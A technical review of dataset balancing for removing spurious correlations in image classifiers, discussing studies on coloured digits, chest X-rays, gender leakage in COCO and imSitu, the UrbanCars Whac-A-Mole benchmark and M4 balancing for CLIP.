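Schrouff and colleagues built the OR pattern into their coloured digits. The label (low or high digit) and the attribute Z were independent in training, but the noise at the top of the image was blue if the digit was high *or* Z was 1, and red otherwise. The network classified 90.3% of such images correctly. On test images where the colour depended on Z alone, so that half the digits of each kind had red noise, accuracy fell to 67.2%, worst-group accuracy was 0.0%, and the equalized odds gap was 0.554.

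In training, red noise always came with the label "low". In the test, half the high digits had red noise, and the network evidently labeled almost all of them low, which explains the zero. If the four cells were equally large, the network was right about 90% of the time in the other three.

This test changed more than the link between label and attribute. High digits with Z=0 had blue noise in training and red noise in the test, so the contents of that cell changed, which is outside the definition of risk invariance. Changing only the proportions of the cells would probably have hurt performance much less, because the strokes are usually enough to identify the digit. The experiment is strong evidence that the network still relied on colour after balancing, but it overstates the effect of changing the link alone.

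Adding an independence penalty to training on the balanced data helped. The researchers used the conditional version, which applies within each label. Among low digits, the noise is red for Z=0 and blue for Z=1, so a network that uses colour treats the two groups differently and incurs the penalty. At medium strengths, accuracy on the test images came close to accuracy on the training distribution, and worst-group accuracy rose markedly. At high strengths, the penalty dominated training. The penalty works on the digits because the strokes remain as a core signal. In the patch example, the patch is the only signal, so the same penalty would leave the network nothing to predict with.

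### Lost data or entangled signals

The two explanations imply different remedies. If balancing fails because it discards too many images, collecting more images or weighting them instead of discarding them should help, but neither will be enough if the signals are entangled.

For the X-rays, there is stronger evidence that balancing hurts because it discards data. In 26 of the 28 settings where balancing did worse than plain pooling, the second hospital's images had been useful. Compton and colleagues also repeated the comparison with both pools cut to the same size, so that balancing no longer meant fewer images. Balancing then hurt in 16% of settings, down from about a quarter. This comparison slightly favors balancing, because a balanced pool of the same size usually contains more ill patients.

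The evidence for entanglement comes from one disease, atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and a linear classifier identified the hospital from the features of the atelectasis networks 93% of the time, compared with 99% for the other labels. This fits the theory, but a simpler explanation is that balancing had less of a link between disease and hospital to remove. Of the seven diseases, atelectasis has the smallest ratio between its highest and lowest rates at the four hospitals.

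The theory also suggests that entanglement with the hospital should be a minor problem here. Balancing fails when the attribute is hard to determine from the image, and the hospital can be identified from these images with very little uncertainty.

Balancing hurt in 16% of settings even at equal size. Some of these results may be due to chance, since each setting had only three runs. Others may reflect attributes that nobody recorded, such as different scanners in different departments of one hospital. The labeling method may also have differed between collections, so that "pneumonia" doesn't mean quite the same thing in each, and matching the rates cannot fix that. Compton and colleagues did not test weighting, which would have kept all the images. They also chose when to stop training by a measure that ignores the hospital, although they had the information to use worst-group accuracy.

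### Nuisance-randomized distillation

Puli and colleagues propose nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), a method for entangled signals. "Nuisance" is their word for the attribute. The method first balances the data, then trains a network whose features reveal as little as possible about the attribute.

The balancing step uses the weight P(Y=y) / P(Y=y | Z=z), which is the joint balancing weight in another form. With two hospitals, the denominator comes from a table of counts. NuRD also handles attributes with too many values for such a table, such as the pixels along the edge of an image, by using a separate network to estimate the probability of the label from those pixels.

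A network that has memorised its training images assigns a probability of 1 to every correct label, so all images with the same label get the same weight and the label stays linked to the attribute. NuRD therefore splits the data into five parts and calculates the weights for each part with a network trained on the other four. Another version instead trains a generator to produce images for any combination of label and attribute, then draws the label and attribute independently.

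In the distillation step, a network turns each balanced image X into features r(X) and predicts the label from them. Training maximises

average log-probability of the correct label − λ × I([Y, r(X)]; Z).

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much information two variables carry about each other and is zero only if they are independent. A second network, the critic, estimates it by learning to distinguish real combinations of label, features and attribute from combinations in which the attribute comes from another image. The better the critic distinguishes them, the more information the label and features carry about the attribute. The two networks train in alternation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

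The penalty is closely related to the one that helped with the digits. Mutual information splits into two parts:

I([Y, r(X)]; Z) = I(Y; Z) + I(r(X); Z | Y).

Balancing has already made the first part zero. The remaining dependence is between features and attribute among images with the same label. The conditional independence penalty also measures this dependence, but it uses the maximum mean discrepancy.

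Puli and colleagues prove that if Z adds no information about Y once the features are known, a classifier trained on those features and balanced data does at least as well as one that ignores the image, however the link between label and attribute changes. NuRD's penalty imposes a slightly stricter condition. Among the features that meet it, those most informative about the label in the balanced data perform best under every version of the link.

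The X-ray experiment combined images from CheXpert and MIMIC. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. The test data reversed these proportions. Half the images in each set showed pneumonia, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attribute was the four-pixel border of each 32-by-32-pixel image. This border contains no lung but carries traces of the scanner and the hospital.

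| Training | Accuracy, training proportions | Accuracy, reversed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 37% |
| NuRD with weights | 75% | 61% |
| NuRD with generated images | 70% | 41% |

The weighted version raised accuracy from worse than guessing to somewhat better, though Puli and colleagues say it is still too low for clinical use. On Waterbirds, again with reversed proportions, it raised accuracy from 66% to 83%, compared with 90% for a network trained on data without the link. These comparisons don't include a network trained with the weights alone, so they don't measure how much the distillation step contributed.

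Cropping out the border did not work. Ordinary training on the cropped X-rays reached only 39% on the reversed data, which fits Compton and colleagues' finding that a few pixels from the centre are enough to identify the hospital. The border is useful in NuRD because it carries information about the hospital traces elsewhere in the image.

The penalty is also sensitive to the choice of λ. When the researchers raised λ from 1 to 5 on Waterbirds, some runs did no better than guessing, and the others averaged 76%. A follow-up, *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022), warns more generally that statistical constraints may not produce models that work well when the distribution changes.

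### Filling the cells with generated images

Balancing with generated images enlarges the small cells, so no data has to be discarded from the large ones. In NuRD, however, the classifier correctly labeled 90% of the generated X-rays but only 41% of the real ones in the reversed test, which suggests that the generated images were a poor substitute.

Generators have improved since then. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, tried them on CheXpert, with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as the label and sex as the attribute. They selected training images so that disease was correlated with sex. At a bias level of 90%, for example, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion. They then added an equal number of generated images with these proportions reversed, which made disease and sex independent in the combined data.

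They compared six ways of generating the images. Some edited a real X-ray, for instance by adding an effusion, while others created one from scratch. The methods also differed in what happened to the patient's other recorded properties, such as age, when the disease changed. The scores below are for unbiased test images. They use the same ranking measure as Makar and colleagues' pneumonia scores, here in per cent, so guessing would score 50:

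| Bias level | Real images only | With generated images, range over methods |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 91.4 | 91.0 to 92.0 |
| 80% | 86.4 | 87.2 to 88.0 |
| 90% | 85.1 | 83.5 to 86.7 |
| 95% | 81.8 | 82.2 to 84.3 |

The gains are modest. At a bias level of 95%, the link lowered the classifier's score by almost 10 points, and the best method recovered 2.5 of them. The generator had learned from the same biased data, in which only 5% of the men had an effusion, so it had few examples to learn from when producing more of them. When the link was total, it had no real examples of the missing combinations of sex and diagnosis, and the classifier scored at most 51.8 with images created from scratch, compared with 50.3 without generated images.

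Generated images helped more when labels were scarce. With labels on only 1% of the data and no link between sex and disease, they raised the score from 78.3 to between 81.9 and 87.2. Since there was no spurious dependence to remove, the improvement must have come from the extra training data. Some of the gain on biased data may also come from the extra data.

Generated images can also strengthen a correlation they were not meant to change. In CheXpert, patients with an effusion are 63 years old on average, and the others are 59. One family of methods redrew a patient's age to match the new diagnosis, so it produced many young healthy patients and many old ill ones. These methods balanced the disease by sex but strengthened its correlation with age. When the classifiers were tested on MIMIC, the gap in scores between the best and worst age groups was 0.087 without generated images. It fell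 to 0.052–0.067 with the methods that did not redraw age in this way, but only to 0.070–0.077 with those that did.

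## Gender-balanced photographs and the UrbanCars test: cues left unbalanced

Balancing removes the link between the label and one recorded attribute, but a photograph contains many other cues that may correlate with both. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether a network would stop revealing people's gender if its training data contained as many men as women for every label. The network still revealed gender, and they suspected that unlabelled cues were the reason. In later experiments, researchers added a second cue to see what happens when only the first is balanced.

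Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on two collections of photographs, COCO and imSitu. On COCO, the networks predicted the objects in a picture, such as a handbag or a skateboard, and most pictures contained several. On imSitu, they predicted the one activity a person was doing, such as cooking. The researchers kept only pictures with people and took each person's gender (recorded as man or woman) from existing captions and annotations.

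### Leakage and amplification

Dataset leakage measures how well gender can be predicted from a picture's true labels. A separate network, called the attacker, receives only the labels, such as "bench, skateboard", and predicts whether the picture shows a man or a woman. Leakage is the share of correct predictions on new pictures. Men and women are equally common in the attacker's data, so a leakage of 50% means that the labels carry no information about gender.

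Model leakage applies the same measure to a trained classifier. A second attacker predicts gender from the classifier's outputs instead of from the true labels.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because a classifier makes mistakes and mistakes blur whatever the labels reveal. Wang and colleagues therefore flip true labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions. They measure accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the classifier finds. Bias amplification is then

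Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a),

where λ_M(a) is the leakage of a model with accuracy a, and λ_D(a) is the dataset leakage after random errors have reduced the labels to the same accuracy. A positive Δ means that the predictions reveal more about gender than they would if the classifier's mistakes were pure chance.

To balance the data, the researchers discarded pictures until each label occurred equally often with men and with women. This was easy on imSitu, where each picture has one activity. On COCO, discarding a picture changes the counts of all its objects at once, and the closest they could get was a ratio of 1.08 between the genders. The results, in per cent except for the number of images:

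| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Dataset leakage | 67.72 | 53.15 | 68.26 | 53.99 |
| Dataset leakage at the model's accuracy | 60.53 | 52.85 | 56.46 | 53.20 |
| Model leakage | 70.46 | 63.22 | 76.93 | 74.83 |
| Amplification | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |
| F1 score | 53.75 | 42.89 | 40.11 | 33.94 |

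After balancing, the labels contained almost no information about gender, yet amplification did not fall. It rose slightly, but the rises mean little. On COCO, the rise was 0.44 points, which is smaller than the uncertainty of 1.11 points in the balanced model's leakage.

Balancing did reduce model leakage, by about 7 points on COCO but only 2 on imSitu. On COCO, adjusted dataset leakage fell by roughly the same amount, so the predictions revealed less about gender than before, but the excess of model leakage over dataset leakage stayed about the same.

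The imSitu result also implies that the network violates equalized odds. If label and gender are independent and the predictions satisfy equalized odds, the predictions contain no information about gender. But an attacker correctly infers gender from them almost 75% of the time on nearly balanced data, so the network's outputs for the same activity differ a good deal between men and women.

Part of the amplification may come from a difference in format, because the attacker on the model receives numerical scores while the attacker on the dataset receives only yes-or-no labels. Scores can carry traces of gender that never change a prediction, such as a slightly higher score for "handbag" in pictures of women. *DPA* (2024) adds that leakage, unlike an older measure based on how often labels and gender occur together, works on balanced data but doesn't give the direction of the amplification.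 An amplification of 10 points, for example, doesn't show which objects the network predicts too often for women. *DPA* proposes its own measure to give the direction.

### Children in cooking scenes

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to unlabeled features that correlate with gender. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking scenes. A network could then learn to predict "cooking" from the presence of children. If children also appear more often with women than with men across all the pictures, the network will predict "cooking" too often for women.

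The numbers below are invented to show how this works. There are 400 pictures, and activity and gender are perfectly balanced:

| | Women, with child | Women, no child | Men, with child | Men, no child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Not cooking | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Half of the women and half of the men were cooking, so the labels don't help an attacker guess gender, and dataset leakage is 50%. A program that answers "cooking" whenever it detects a child is right for 240 of the 400 pictures. It answers "cooking" for 50% of the women and 30% of the men. An attacker who guesses "woman" for each "cooking" answer and "man" for the rest is also right for 240 pictures, so model leakage is 60% and amplification is 10 points.

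Joint balancing can't improve this dataset, because every weight already equals one. Someone who had labeled which photographs show children could balance that variable too. Researchers have tried balancing many variables at once for the image-text model CLIP.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. Wang and colleagues call it only likely, and they did not measure how often children or any other unlabelled feature appeared. Leakage could also come directly from the people in the pictures. The networks had been pretrained on other photographs and probably already encoded hair and clothing, and fine-tuning on a few thousand balanced pictures may not stop such features from affecting the scores.

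Another of their tests suggests that both sources matter. They blacked out the rectangles containing people in the original, unbalanced data before training. Amplification fell from 9.93 to 5.29 on COCO and from 20.47 to 10.08 on imSitu. About half of the amplification therefore depended on what the people looked like, and the rest on their surroundings or on the size and position of the rectangles. The F1 score fell too, by 12 points on COCO and 17 on imSitu, because the rectangles also hid objects and poses.

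### Could the smaller dataset explain it?

The balanced COCO set had only 27% of the original pictures, and the model trained on it performed much worse. Adjusting the dataset leakage for accuracy partly corrects for this, because it compares each model's predictions with equally inaccurate labels. But the number of training pictures could affect how closely a model's mistakes correlate with gender, as well as how many it makes, and the adjustment accounts only for the number of mistakes.

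*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found such an effect in networks trained on between 10% and 100% of CIFAR-100, a collection of small images. Accuracy rose steadily with more data, but amplification, under a different measure, was highest with intermediate amounts. A network that has not learned a bias cannot amplify it, and one with plenty of data models the true proportions better. Shrinking COCO could therefore have raised or lowered amplification, and might have hidden a real benefit of balancing. Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a network trained on an unbalanced set of 6,156 pictures, which would have shown the effect of size alone.

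The paper also reports results for a milder form of balancing, in which neither gender could appear with any object more than twice as often as the other. This kept 15,473 COCO pictures, and the F1 score was 51.95, less than two points below the original dataset's score. Dataset leakage fell to 56.77, three quarters of the way to the fully balanced figure, but amplification was still 9.73. The loss of data is therefore unlikely to be the main reason amplification persisted.

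### Training the network to hide gender

Wang and colleagues use a remedy that resembles an independence penalty. They train a critic network to predict gender from the classifier's internal features, and they train the classifier to minimise its ordinary loss minus a multiple of the critic's loss. This favours features that predict the label but not gender.

The best version applied the critic to the last convolutional layer, close to the output. On the original data, it cut amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 on COCO and from 20.47 to 6.63 on imSitu. The F1 score fell by only 1.2 points on COCO and 2.3 on imSitu, a much better tradeoff between amplification and accuracy than blacking people out.

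The critic compares all men with all women, so on unbalanced data it conflicts with accuracy, as a marginal penalty does. Balancing the data first removes most of this conflict, and the combination gave the lowest amplification, 2.51 on COCO and 4.64 on imSitu. But discarding pictures and adding the critic together lowered the F1 score on COCO from 53.75 to 38.98.

### Gender cues throughout the picture

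How many cues would somebody have to balance? Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained networks to predict gender from altered versions of COCO pictures. They did this only to find out which parts of a picture carry cues, and they oppose automated gender recognition in practice. The scores use the same ranking measure as the chest X-ray studies, in per cent, so guessing would score 50:

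| What the network could see | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4 |
| Only the people, on a black background | 92.7 |
| Only the surroundings, with people's outlines filled in black | 79.6 |
| Only a list of the labelled objects | 75.4 |
| Only people's outlines, filled in white | 74.8 |
| Only the surroundings, with rectangles over the people | 70.8 |
| Only the positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 |
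| Only the average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0 |

A classifier given only a picture's average colour, as three numbers, predicted gender better than chance, probably because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the strongest cues for men, and hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears for women. But a classifier given only a list of which objects were present, restricted to 10 of COCO's 80 objects chosen at random, still scored 58.0. The results were similar when the pictures contained equal numbers of men and women, and most of the tests also gave scores above chance on a second dataset, OpenImages.

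These tests show that the cues exist. Meister and colleagues stress that a network trained for another task will not necessarily use them, and that using them will not necessarily cause harm. They conclude that trying to remove every cue is futile, because many are part of what an object classifier has to recognise, and they recommend methods that account for gender over methods that try to hide it.

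Meister and colleagues also examined a version of Wang and colleagues' remedy that removes gender cues from the picture. They found that 76.8% of the removed pixels were in the background, and present this as evidence that the method mostly targets the scene. But deleting pixels at random would probably take an even larger share from the background, since people labelled as women fill 18% of a COCO picture on average and people labelled as men 13%. The method still removed real information, erasing a fifth of the background on average. It was also the weakest of the three versions that Wang and colleagues tried, with an amplification of 8.02 on COCO.

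### A green cross on the digits

Real photographs contain too many cues for researchers to isolate the effect of one, so Schrouff and colleagues added a second cue, a green cross, to their coloured digits. The cross appeared at the top of each image, on one side for 80% of the low digits and on the other side for 90% of the high ones. If low and high digits are equally common, a classifier that uses only the cross is right 85% of the time.

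The researchers then balanced label and colour jointly and ignored the cross. The network's accuracy was 0.769 on data with the same proportions as its training set, but only 0.647 on images where neither the colour nor the cross was related to the label. Worst-group accuracy was 0.555. If accuracy depended only on whether the cross was on its usual side, these figures imply that the network was right about 82% of the time when the cross was on that side and 47% of the time when it was on the other.

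Among images of the same colour, only the pen strokes may depend on the label. The original coloured digits met this condition, but the cross violates it, and balancing the colour does not remove the cross's dependence on the label. Balancing weakened the correlation between cross and colour from −0.60 to −0.16. Because some correlation remained, a network that used the cross also treated the two colours slightly differently. The equalized odds gap for colour was 0.094, compared with 0.018 without the cross.

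The cross may not explain all of the drop in accuracy from the earlier balanced network's 0.880. That network trained on 30,000 balanced images, whereas in this experiment the researchers generated an unbalanced set and then balanced it. If they balanced it by subsampling, only about 3,000 images were left. The new network was less accurate on its own training distribution than a program that reads the cross, so it had evidently not learned the task well. The fall from 0.769 to 0.647 is better evidence of the cross's effect, because both figures come from the same network.

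Schrouff and colleagues added a conditional independence penalty, which had helped with the entangled colours, but here it made the results worse. Accuracy on the training distribution levelled off, accuracy on the test images was low, and worst-group accuracy dropped to chance. They suggest that the network had come to rely on the cross alone. This is a conjecture, since using the pen strokes also satisfies the penalty and the theory doesn't imply that a network would stop using them. But a penalty aimed at colour does little to prevent a network from relying on the cross.

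### UrbanCars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a more realistic test with two cues of equal statistical strength. Each UrbanCars image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. Sedans and hatchbacks are labeled "urban", and trucks and vans are labeled "country". The two cues are the background, which is urban (an alley or crosswalk) or rural (a forest or field road), and the object, which is also urban (a fire hydrant or stop sign) or rural (a cow or horse).

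In training, the background matches the car 95% of the time. So does the object, independently of the background. *GRIT* (2025) gives the resulting counts for each type of car:

| | Usual object | Unusual object |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 3,610 | 190 |
| Unusual background | 190 | 10 |

Each label has 4,000 images, so balancing the labels would change nothing. In the test set, all eight combinations of car, background and object are equally common.

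Li and colleagues first measured accuracy in the training proportions, then how far it changed when the background, the object or both were unusual. They call these differences gaps, and a gap near zero is best. They trained ResNet-50 networks with several methods that need recorded attributes, giving each method the background, the object or both. The table shows accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

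| Method | Recorded attribute | Accuracy | Gap, unusual background | Gap, unusual object | Gap, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Cell subsampling | background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Cell subsampling | object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Cell subsampling | both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
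| Group DRO | object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | background | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting | object | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting | both | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

Whenever a method used only one attribute, the gap for that attribute shrank and the gap for the other grew. The same happened with a fourth method, domain-independent training, which gives the network separate outputs for each attribute value. Li and colleagues compare this pattern to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. The worst case was subsampling by object, after which the network classified only about 33% of images with an unusual background and a usual object correctly. That is far below chance, and ordinary training reached about 82% on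 the same kind of image.

Recording both attributes prevented the problem, but accuracy weighted by the training proportions fell to 71.1%. The smallest cell has 10 images, so subsampling all eight cells to that size leaves 80 of the 8,000 images.

### Why one gap grows when the other shrinks

A larger gap does not have to mean that the network gives the second cue more weight. Suppose the car's shape alone favours the correct type by odds of r to 1. Each cue matches the label 95% of the time, so an ideal classifier multiplies the odds by 19 for a usual background or object and divides them by 19 for an unusual one. Balancing the background removes its factor and leaves the object's factor as it was:

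| | Odds for the correct type, original data | After balancing the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both usual | 361r | 19r |
| Only background unusual | r | 19r |
| Only object unusual | r | r/19 |
| Both unusual | r/361 | r/19 |

In the original data, a usual background offsets an unusual object. After balancing by background, it no longer does, so the classifier makes more mistakes on images with a usual background and an unusual object, even though the object counts for exactly as much as before. The odds are the same whether or not the background is also unusual, which fits the nearly equal gaps of −36.4 and −35.8 for subsampling by background. Subsampling by object also gives nearly equal gaps, −60.2 and −62.4. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting don't show this pattern, probably because they reduced the network's use of the recorded cue without eliminating it.

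The table of odds also shows that images with two unusual cues become easier to classify, an improvement that the Whac-A-Mole comparison obscures. In the experiments, the gap for these images shrank under all the single-attribute methods. Subsampling by background clearly improved worst-group accuracy over all eight cells. Accuracy rose from about 28% to 57% on images with two unusual cues and was about 56% on images with only an unusual object. Subsampling by object barely helped.

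### Methods that do not need the attribute

Li and colleagues also tested methods that try to find the rare images without using recorded attributes. The results of Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to a first network's mistakes, depended on how long that network had trained. After one epoch, the gap was −8.1 for unusual backgrounds and −13.3 for unusual objects. After two epochs, the gaps were −23.3 and −5.3. The gaps changed more for EIIL, which uses an early network to divide the data into groups. Its background gap went from −4.2 to −21.5, and its object gap went from −24.7 to −6.8.

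The reversal occurs because ordinary training picks up the background cue before the object cue. After one epoch, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The first network's mistakes therefore reveal mainly the background shortcut after one epoch and more of the object shortcut after two, and no single stopping point reveals both.

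General techniques for altering training images did not solve the problem either. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, widened the background gap to −45.0. Cutout and AugMix each widened one gap too, but by about a point or less, which could be chance.

The researchers' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, works without recorded attributes, but someone must name the shortcuts in advance. For UrbanCars, it creates some images with swapped backgrounds and others with swapped objects. The network has one shared body and three final layers, one for the original images and one for each altered kind. Another layer estimates which kind of image the input is and weights the three outputs accordingly. Accuracy was 96.7%, with gaps of −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9.

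Having to name the shortcuts is a serious limitation, because nobody can balance a cue before someone notices it. Li and colleagues discovered that many training images of cartons in ImageNet, a widely used collection, carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. Changing the texture of the training images, a common way to make networks rely more on shape, left the watermarks visible and increased the network's tendency to predict "carton".

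Newer methods do better on UrbanCars. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that its method, Peel, reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% when working from a hand-made list, compared with 88.5% for ShortcutProbe and 20.0% for ordinary training. The paper also counts how many predictions change when only the background or only the object in a test image is swapped, which measures reliance more directly than an accuracy gap does. Swapping the background changed 22.9% of predictions under ordinary training and 1.0% with Peel. Swapping the object changed 18.0% under ordinary training and 0.3% with Peel.

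### Strong and weak shortcuts

Adding a second shortcut can also make a network more robust. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on versions of ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, with backgrounds, watermarks or both as cues to the label. They tested the classifiers on images with random backgrounds and watermarks. Training with backgrounds alone gave the worst results and training with watermarks alone did much less harm, so they call the background a strong shortcut and the watermark a weak one. With both cues, performance was between the two, apparently because the watermark reduced the network's reliance on the background.

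The Whac-A-Mole experiment tested a different change to the data, though its result seems to conflict with this one. Zhao and colleagues added cues, while Li and colleagues neutralised one of two existing cues. If two cues together give a result between those of each alone, a network should become less robust when the weak cue is removed and more robust when the strong one is removed.

UrbanCars partly fits this prediction. Both cues match the label equally often, but the background was the stronger shortcut: the network learned it first and lost more accuracy when the background was unusual. Balancing the background roughly halved the gap for images with two unusual cues. Balancing the object reduced that gap by only about a tenth and left the network worse than guessing on unusual backgrounds. Zhao and colleagues call their finding an assumption, say that it holds "often", and base it on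 one collection of images. Using it also requires knowing which shortcut is stronger before choosing what to balance.

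## CLIP: balancing many variables at once

Unlabelled cues, such as children in cooking scenes, can spoil a balanced dataset, so the obvious next step is to label more cues and balance them too. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried this on a large scale with CLIP, which consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. The networks learn from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with several candidate captions, such as "nurse" and "pilot", and picks the closest.

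The team trained more than 150 models, nearly all on a billion image-text pairs from the web dataset WebLI. The attribute was perceived gender and the labels were occupations. A billion pairs are too many to tag by hand, so a classifier tagged the images and a keyword search tagged the captions.

### Two kinds of bias

Representation bias is the difference between how often a group appears and how often it should appear, |P(Z=1) − π|, where π is a target someone has to choose. If the target is 50% and men appear in 80% of the pictures of people, the bias is 30 points. Association bias is the difference in how often an occupation appears with each group, |P(Y=1|Z=1) − P(Y=1|Z=0)|. Kamiran and Calders measured discrimination the same way. Attribute balancing removes representation bias from the data, and joint balancing removes association bias.

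Both definitions also apply to a trained model, with its predicted probabilities in place of the tags. To measure representation bias, the team showed each model 8,000 ImageNet pictures and compared the average probabilities of "man" and "woman". A model should favour neither when it has no evidence about gender. To measure association bias, they used three collections of pictures of people and compared how strongly each model linked occupations to men and to women.

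### How the balancing algorithm works

The algorithm is called Multi-Modal Moment Matching, or M4. Here is an invented set of 1,000 pictures to try it on:

| | Men (Z=1) | Women (Z=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots (Y=1) | 80 | 20 |
| Others (Y=0) | 420 | 480 |

Men and women are equally common, so with a target of 50% there is no representation bias. But 16% of the men and 4% of the women are pilots, which is an association bias of 12 percentage points.

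M4 gives each picture a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. The weights have to satisfy two kinds of constraint, within small tolerances ε:

|E[q (Z − π)]| ≤ ε_R

|E[q (Z − π) Y]| ≤ ε_D.

With π = 1/2 and no tolerance, the first constraint requires the kept data to have as many men as women, and the second requires the same among pilots. Together they make gender and occupation independent. The first constraint makes π the share of men in the kept data, so the left side of the second is a multiple of the covariance between gender and occupation. The second constraint sets this covariance to zero, which means independence for two yes-or-no variables. With more groups and occupations, there is one constraint of the first kind for each group and one of the second kind for each combination of group and occupation.

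In the example, the largest exactly balanced set has 880 of the 1,000 pictures. It contains 20 male pilots (a quarter of them), all 20 female pilots, all 420 other men and 420 other women (seven eighths of them).

Many sets of weights can satisfy the constraints, so M4 looks for the one that stays closest to a chosen average η, the share of the data to keep. It goes through the examples one at a time and maintains a price for violating each constraint. If all examples are equally valuable, the weight of the current one is

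q = η − (v·a + μ), cut off at 0 and 1.

The list a gives how far this example pushes each constraint towards a violation, v holds a penalty for each constraint, and μ keeps the average weight at η. An example of a male pilot pushes towards a violation, so its weight falls. After each example, M4 raises the penalties for the constraints that the example pushed further towards a violation and lowers the others. M4 makes one small update per example, so it is feasible for billions of examples.

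Sometimes no set of weights satisfies every constraint. In the example, any selection of 900 pictures includes at least 20 that upset the balance. M4 therefore treats the constraints as soft, adding each violation, multiplied by a constant V, to the quantity it minimises. Some bias remains as a result, and each further constraint can make the others harder to satisfy.

### Proxies

Balancing gender against occupations may not be enough, for the reason Wang and colleagues suspected. CLIP might still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call such variables proxies, and they used a language model to generate 42 of them, including briefcases, tools and helmets. In one version of the data, M4 had to make gender independent of the proxies as well as the occupations.

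Alabdulmohsin and colleagues justify this with a causal graph in which label, attribute and proxies all affect the image. If a proxy is correlated with both gender and the core signal, the core signal varies with gender even when occupation does not. Removing the correlation between gender and the proxy prevents this, but only if the list of proxies is complete. Balancing an incomplete list can increase the dependence on gender. Suppose a model gives a picture one point towards "manager" for a briefcase and one for a desk. Briefcases appear with 30% of men and 10% of women, and desks with 10% of men and 30% of women, so both groups average 0.4 points. Balancing only the briefcases, at 20% for each group, changes the averages to 0.3 for men and 0.5 for women.

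In the experiments, balancing reduced both kinds of bias. Adding proxies reduced representation bias further, particularly in models with longer embeddings and more training data, but made association bias worse than balancing without them. The team thinks the extra constraints probably competed with the original ones. That is hard to reconcile with their choice of η = 90%, which they describe as the highest rate at which the constraints could still be met. An incomplete list of proxies would also explain the result.

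The two biases also responded differently to when the model trained on balanced data. Some models saw the original data first and the balanced data last, and others the reverse. Representation bias depended on which data came last, even if that was only the final 10% of training, so briefly fine-tuning on balanced data corrects it. Association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of order, so fine-tuning at the end removes only part of it. The team therefore recommends balancing from the start.

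The balanced models could still distinguish men from women about as well as the other models, with no statistically significant difference.

Balancing alone can fail to remove a classifier's dependence on even a single attribute. The team also ran M4 on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, with sex as the attribute. M4 cut the gap in predictions between the sexes from 18.6 to 9.1 points, while the error rate rose from 14.5% to 15.6%. Methods that changed the training or the decision thresholds reduced the gap to about one point, with error rates between 16.4% and 19.9%.

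### Better at classifying, worse at finding captions

Balancing tended to improve CLIP's classification of pictures and to harm retrieval, which is finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. This happened mainly because M4 can only remove bias by discarding pictures of people, which made the detected label "adult" about 25% rarer. ImageNet contains few people, so a model trained on a larger share of other pictures does better on it. In COCO, which the researchers used to test retrieval, about 40% of the images have captions that mention people. Discarding pictures of people at random also improved classification and harmed retrieval, so gender had little to do with either change.

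The harm disappeared in a later comparison, where the team filtered out pairs whose caption did not fit the image and used SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different training loss. Both SigLIP models trained on ten billion examples, one of them with balancing and proxies. All figures are in per cent:

| | Not balanced | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Largest association bias, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
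| Largest association bias, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest association bias, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy without examples | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| COCO, right caption among the first five | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| COCO, right picture among the first five | 73.4 | 73.7 |

For the first three rows, the model was shown one man and one woman and had to pick which of them had a given occupation. A bias of 38.8 means that for the worst occupation it chose one gender about 69% of the time, and 29.9 means about 65%. The bias fell, but most of it remains. The gains in quality are small and have no error estimates. The data filter, the architecture and the amount of training all changed together, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them prevented the harm.

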